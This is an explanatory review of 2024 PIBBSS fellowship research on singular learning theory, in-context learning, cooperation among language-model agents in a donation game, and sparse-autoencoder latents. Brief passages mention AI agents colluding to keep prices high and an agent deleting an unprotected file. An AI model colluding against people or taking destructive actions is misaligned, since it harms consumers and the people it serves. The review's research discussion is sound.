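According to PIBBSS, Liokumovich derived constant and higher-order terms of the free energy and extended the Jeffreys prior to singular cases. The extra terms could matter when two solutions have the same λ and m, because the leading terms then do not distinguish them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) gives an approximation for how the prior affects the constant term. For example, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero penalises solutions with larger weights more.

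Liokumovich's results seem to be public only in a talk and PIBBSS's short summaries, so it is hard to judge how general they are. Liokumovich lists two AI safety papers, but one is from January 2024, before the fellowship, and the other, from 2026, is about how language models represent the night sky.

Liokumovich's project was titled "Minimum Description Length for singular models". Minimum description length is the idea that the best model is the one that allows the shortest message describing the data. In October 2025, other researchers (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues) published a closely related result in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They considered messages that first describe a parameter setting and then the data, and proved that such a message need only be λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1) longer than one from a sender who knows the true source of the data.

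Urdshals and colleagues then tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They stored the weights less and less precisely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training. This is encouraging, but the estimates of λ are sensitive to technical choices and probably differ from the true values. The paper did not come out of Liokumovich's project, since Liokumovich does not appear among its authors or in its acknowledgements. It also does not replace the project, because it leaves the constant term unspecified.

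The clearest lasting effect is on Liokumovich's career. In autumn 2026, Liokumovich was teaching a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Institute and accepting students to work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

### How networks learn during training

Watanabe's theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm uses a small random batch of data to estimate which change to the parameters would reduce the loss, then adjusts them. Because the batch is random, every step is noisy. Erickson studied what happens if this noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large jumps are much more common than under a bell curve. Such jumps could move a network from one solution to another that it would otherwise take a very long time to reach. PIBBSS describes the project as an investigation of what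 this implies for learning and links only the talk, so there is no written result to assess.

Mainali's talk was about solvable models of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) is about how this ability develops during training. Mainali and Teixeira used a one-layer transformer without the usual non-linear step in its attention mechanism, the part that combines information from different places in the prompt. They trained it to infer a linear rule from examples and derived equations for how its parameters change.

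The model learns each direction in the input data separately, at a speed proportional to the square of the variance in that direction. It therefore learns a direction with twice the variance about four times as fast. The loss stays almost flat until the model learns the next direction, then drops suddenly. These drops follow from smooth equations and uneven data, although people sometimes take sudden improvements in AI models as a sign that something qualitatively new has happened.

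Mainali and Teixeira also looked for these stages in ordinary transformers. In small models with at least two layers, measures suggested by the theory showed characteristic dips around the time in-context learning appeared. A one-layer model, which failed at the task, did not show the same pattern. In a network trained on modular arithmetic, the directions used by the weights stabilized only when the network began to do well on new problems, long after it had mastered its training examples. These are correlations in a few small models, and the exact solution relies on strong assumptions, such as the inputs and tasks sharing the same main directions. The work is still a good example of the testable theory PIBBSS wanted. The paper appeared in workshop proceedings in 2026, but its acknowledgments credit the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, so it should not count as a result of the 2024 cohort.

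### Concepts of mind and measures of emergence

Bagiński asked which concepts we need in order to think clearly about minds, agency and alignment. PIBBSS says the project used the "hermeneutic net" method, apparently the one that the blogger tsvibt described in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023). The idea is that we cannot design an AI that wants what people want until we have better concepts for minds, so we should revise our existing concepts and create new ones. tsvibt presented this as the obvious thing to try but did not promise that it would work. Bagiński presented "preliminary results" at the symposium. This kind of work has no theorem to prove or experiment to run, so it is difficult to know when a concept has improved. A reasonable test would be whether other researchers start to use the new concepts.

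Spychala, who participated part-time, explored whether mathematical measures of emergence could help evaluate the safety of AI systems. Many such measures quantify information that the parts of a system carry only in combination. In the simplest example, two fair coin flips together determine their XOR, but neither flip alone gives any information about it. A similar measure might reveal behavior in a group of AI agents that nobody could detect by examining each agent separately. To be useful for safety, it would also have to distinguish dangerous coordination from harmless coordination. PIBBSS calls the project a preliminary investigation and links only to a talk.

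## What did the projects on language models find?

Six of the twelve fellows worked on existing language models, and two of their projects led to detailed written results. In Aron Vallinder's experiment, cooperation grew over generations of language-model agents, but with only one of three models, and not every time. Matthew Clarke found that the features researchers extract from a network often occur together, and that some make sense only as a group. PIBBSS describes the other four projects only briefly.

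### A donation game over ten generations

People often help strangers who will never repay them, partly because a reputation for helping brings them help from others. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether groups of AI agents would develop it without anyone programming it in. The test is a game for 12 agents that all run on the same language model:

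1. Each agent reads the rules, writes a strategy and receives 10 units of a resource.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor gives up any amount, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round.
3. The six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own versions.
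4. The new group of 12 plays again, for ten generations in all.

Agents who receive in the last round have an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, and survival depends on the average score.

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the agents' average resources at the end of the game. If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10 units, and if everyone always gives everything, it reaches 30,720. The measure magnifies small differences in generosity. By the game's arithmetic, a group that always gives 45% averages about 260 units at the end, and one that always gives 50% averages about 390.

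Before giving, the donor sees what share the recipient gave in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This chain matters because the rule of helping those who have helped others is unstable. Agents who help everyone do just as well as agents who check reputations, so the checkers can die out, and free riders then prosper. In stable norms, an agent can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without losing its own good reputation. To apply such a norm, donors need to know how the recipient's earlier partner had behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain to one step, cooperation increased less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disappeared with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

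They also say that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would prevent direct reciprocity, but this can't be quite right because each agent has only 11 possible partners in 12 rounds. The error probably matters little, since the donor's prompt contains no record of earlier rounds apart from the chain.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. They then added an option to punish, in which a donor could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

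| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over ten generations | Grew in three of five runs | Rose in several runs, then crashed | Fell slightly in all five runs |
| Change in donations per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Effect of the punishment option on resources | Increase | Large decrease | Little change |
| Share of encounters with punishment | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |

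### Was the cooperation reliable?

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "reliably generates cooperative communities", but they also write that its success is not guaranteed. The second description is better, because two of the five Claude runs failed. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They could have afforded a larger sample, since twenty more Claude runs at $10.21 each would have cost about $200.

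Average donations in the first generation were 44% and 47% in the two failed runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum of early generosity to avoid ending in mutual defection. The numbers fit this idea but are weak evidence for it, because even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten. A better test would start many groups at chosen levels of generosity.

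It is also unclear how much of the growth came from selection, in which generous agents survive because others reward them. In the best Claude run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run, but Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Claude may make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, whether or not generosity helps agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out.

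Claude's strategies became much more elaborate over time. One from the first generation opens with a 40% donation and then matches the average of the donations in the chain, within limits. One from the tenth opens with 62% and gives the three donations different weights. Some of the added detail does nothing, such as the later strategy's rule to increase donations near the end of the game, because the agents do not know when the game will end.

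According to the paper's abstract, Claude can use punishment to achieve higher scores. But Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or roughly four times in about 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat of punishment may have made agents more generous, or the second set of runs may have started better. Gemini's losses are easier to explain, because its agents punished in one encounter out of seven and each punishment destroyed resources on both sides.

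Vallinder and Hughes list several other limits. Each group ran on a single model, whereas real agents will meet agents built on other models. Real companies do not replace their agents in distinct generations. The experiment used one game, which may appear more often in some models' training data than in others', and the researchers did not try many prompts. They also note that cooperation can be harmful, for example if companies' agents agree to keep prices high. Their firmest conclusion is that language models are not universally capable of evolving human-like cooperation, and the results support that. The work was accepted as an extended abstract at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

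### What later studies changed

The later studies below used newer models, but they also changed the game or the way agents evolve, so they cannot show whether the original result would repeat.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) suggests that the reputation norms models use to judge donors in a similar game have improved. Most model families were moving away from treating every refusal to give as bad, and toward excusing refusals when the recipient has a bad reputation, a norm that supports more cooperation. However, nearly all the models' judgements also varied with the donor's and recipient's apparent gender and cultural background.

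A model may judge others by a good norm and still not follow it. In *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they faced only once. The benchmark compares four remedies: repeating the game, reputation systems, mediators that can decide for the agents, and contracts that make payments depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best. This gives people who deploy agents a reason to set up enforceable agreements rather than wait for good norms to evolve.

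*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copy the agents of more successful peers, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups in all three games. In groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. Claude's success in groups of 12 may therefore not hold in the much larger populations that companies could deploy.

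*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) examines whether agents become more generous through rewriting alone. It adds a neutral condition without selection to show which changes happen anyway. But its agents do not know the rules of their market and cannot plan around them, whereas planning was central to the 2024 experiment. Using the same control in the donation game would reveal more about Claude.

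### Features that occur together

Clarke's project concerned a tool for looking inside a single model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. It converts the activity x, a list of numbers, into a usually longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the copy x̂ close to x while keeping the sum of f's entries small, which pushes most of them to zero. Clarke and colleagues call the entries of f latents, because they may differ from the features the network uses.

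Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting texts that activate it and looking for what the texts have in common. This works best if latents are independent, so that each means the same thing regardless of which others are active. Clarke and colleagues tested this assumption on two small language models, OpenAI's GPT2-Small and Google's Gemma-2-2b. They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token, which is a word or part of a word. If one latent is active on 10% of tokens and another on 5%, both should be active on 0.5% of tokens by chance.

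Many pairs coincided much less often than chance predicts, and some coincided much more often. PIBBSS calls this pattern heavy-tailed. Clarke and colleagues write only that the distribution is broader than expected. Their claim is weaker because "heavy-tailed" also describes how slowly extreme values become rarer.

To find groups, they scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that activate both divided by the number that activate at least one. This stops latents that are active almost everywhere from dominating. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents, and plotted how the latents in a group were active together.

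In one group of eight latents in GPT2-Small, seven each respond to a day of the week. The eighth is active alongside any of the seven when the day's name has no space before it. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space. Examined alone, the eighth latent could be mistaken for a second latent for Tuesday. PIBBSS had criticised interpretability researchers for not ruling out such alternative explanations.

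The days of the week form a ring in the correct order when plotted, as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* had already found for GPT-2. Gemma-2-2b has a group in which latents for "some of" and "all of" combine at different strengths. When "some of" is stronger, the text tends to contain phrases like "many of", and when "all of" is stronger, phrases like "almost all of". Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. For example, several latents for "how" are active together when the word could introduce either a question or a statement.

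Departures from chance are expected, because topics and words occur together in ordinary text. The more important finding is that some latents have a meaning in combination that isn't apparent from each one alone. Clarke and colleagues searched for interpretable examples by hand, so it is hard to tell how common this is. In the written study, they say that latents remain largely interpretable one by one. But in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, the abstract of the symposium talk, Clarke (2024) says that interpreting them one by one works for only some of the groups.

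The groups might also come from the SAE rather than the language model. A small SAE may have room only for "red" and "circle", while a larger one can give "red circle" its own latent. Consistent with this, latents occurred together less often in larger SAEs. Clarke later said that the link to how the model itself combines concepts was unclear, and that the method probably worked in only a few cases and did not seem scalable.

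### Would larger autoencoders solve the problem?

Other research suggests that training larger SAEs to reduce co-occurrence would create a different problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some latents in larger SAEs combine latents from smaller ones, as in the "red circle" example. Such latents may occur together less often, but they hide the simpler concepts they contain.

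Larger SAEs can also develop gaps in what their latents detect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which Bhatnagar and Bloom co-wrote, described how a general latent can fail to activate on an input it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for fruit might stay inactive on the word "apple" because the apple latent already covers it. The two latents then no longer occur together, but only because the fruit latent has become less accurate, so a fall in co-occurrence is not always an improvement.

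Larger SAEs also do not converge on one correct set of features. EleutherAI, an AI research group, trained two SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and found that they shared only about 53% of their features. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs. Co-occurrence can also prevent an SAE from finding the right features. In experiments on artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that its training method recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence was below a critical level.

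Some researchers have tried to change the SAE itself. A standard SAE can represent Starbucks with latents for "star" and "coffee", but it can represent a text that happens to mention both in the same way. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for interactions between latents to tell the two cases apart. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) instead penalises latents that a combination of other latents could replace, and uses lower co-occurrence as one measure of success.

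Others have adopted Clarke's idea of studying latents in groups. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) cite the 2024 study as an important precedent and use the same Jaccard score. They removed latents that had little to do with biology, then mapped which of the rest occurred together in a biology textbook. Material from the same chapter appeared close together on the map. This is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the method, because they had also used the chapter divisions to choose which latents to keep.

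Interpreting latents in groups is also difficult. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats the whole set of active latents as the unit to interpret. On artificial inputs, a simple rule predicted the set for a combination of concepts from the sets for the individual concepts, but the rule seemed to fail on natural text. Clarke's objection to reading latents one at a time has held up well, but researchers still lack a reliable way to read them together.

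### Planning, beliefs, consciousness and geometry

Agustín Martínez Suñé combined language models with automated planning, in which a program searches for a series of actions that achieves a goal. The planner uses a formal description of what each action requires and changes, which also lets it check that a plan breaks no stated rule. PIBBSS says the framework gives measurable safety guarantees for language-model agents, but does not report a specific guarantee or test. The main difficulty is that a guarantee covers only what the formal description includes. For example, the planner cannot keep an agent from deleting a file that someone forgot to mark as protected. The project is closer to the top-down design of safe systems than to PIBBSS's own bet on understanding trained ones. According to PIBBSS's listing, Martínez Suñé's symposium talk addressed whether such hybrid methods are the path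 to safe agents.

Baram Sosis tried several ways to measure what a language model believes during chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. One natural approach, which Sosis may or may not have used, is to stop the model after each step and measure how likely it is to give each possible answer. A model might give one answer when interrupted and another if allowed to continue, so researchers have to show that any measure of its beliefs captures something the model uses. Sosis also tried to apply models of bounded rationality, which describe how agents decide with limited time and information. PIBBSS reports no result from either part of the project.

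Euan McLean proposed experiments to look for phenomenal consciousness in language models (whether there is anything it is like to be one). They focus on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state, so metacognition would be relevant evidence. However, a language model can learn to talk about its inner life by imitating people. McLean distinguished direct from indirect metacognition, which presumably separates a model that has access to its own states from one that infers them as an outsider could. McLean's mentor praised the "particularly valuable new ideas". PIBBSS describes proposed experiments, not completed ones.

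McLean also examined computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. If this view is false, a language model could pass every test of metacognition and still not be conscious. PIBBSS says the project led McLean to "significant updates" on whether the view is valid. It links to a post but does not say in its summary which way McLean's opinion moved.

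Jan Bauer studied the geometry of in-context learning, focusing on chain-of-thought reasoning. PIBBSS says Bauer explored its geometric properties but does not report what they were. Computational neuroscientists often treat the activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and study the shapes these points form. The same approach works for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit. This approach differs from Mainali's solvable models, which simplify the network until its learning can be calculated exactly. A shape that appears whenever a model reasons well could be a by-product of the reasoning, so researchers would need to alter the shape and see whether the reasoning changes.
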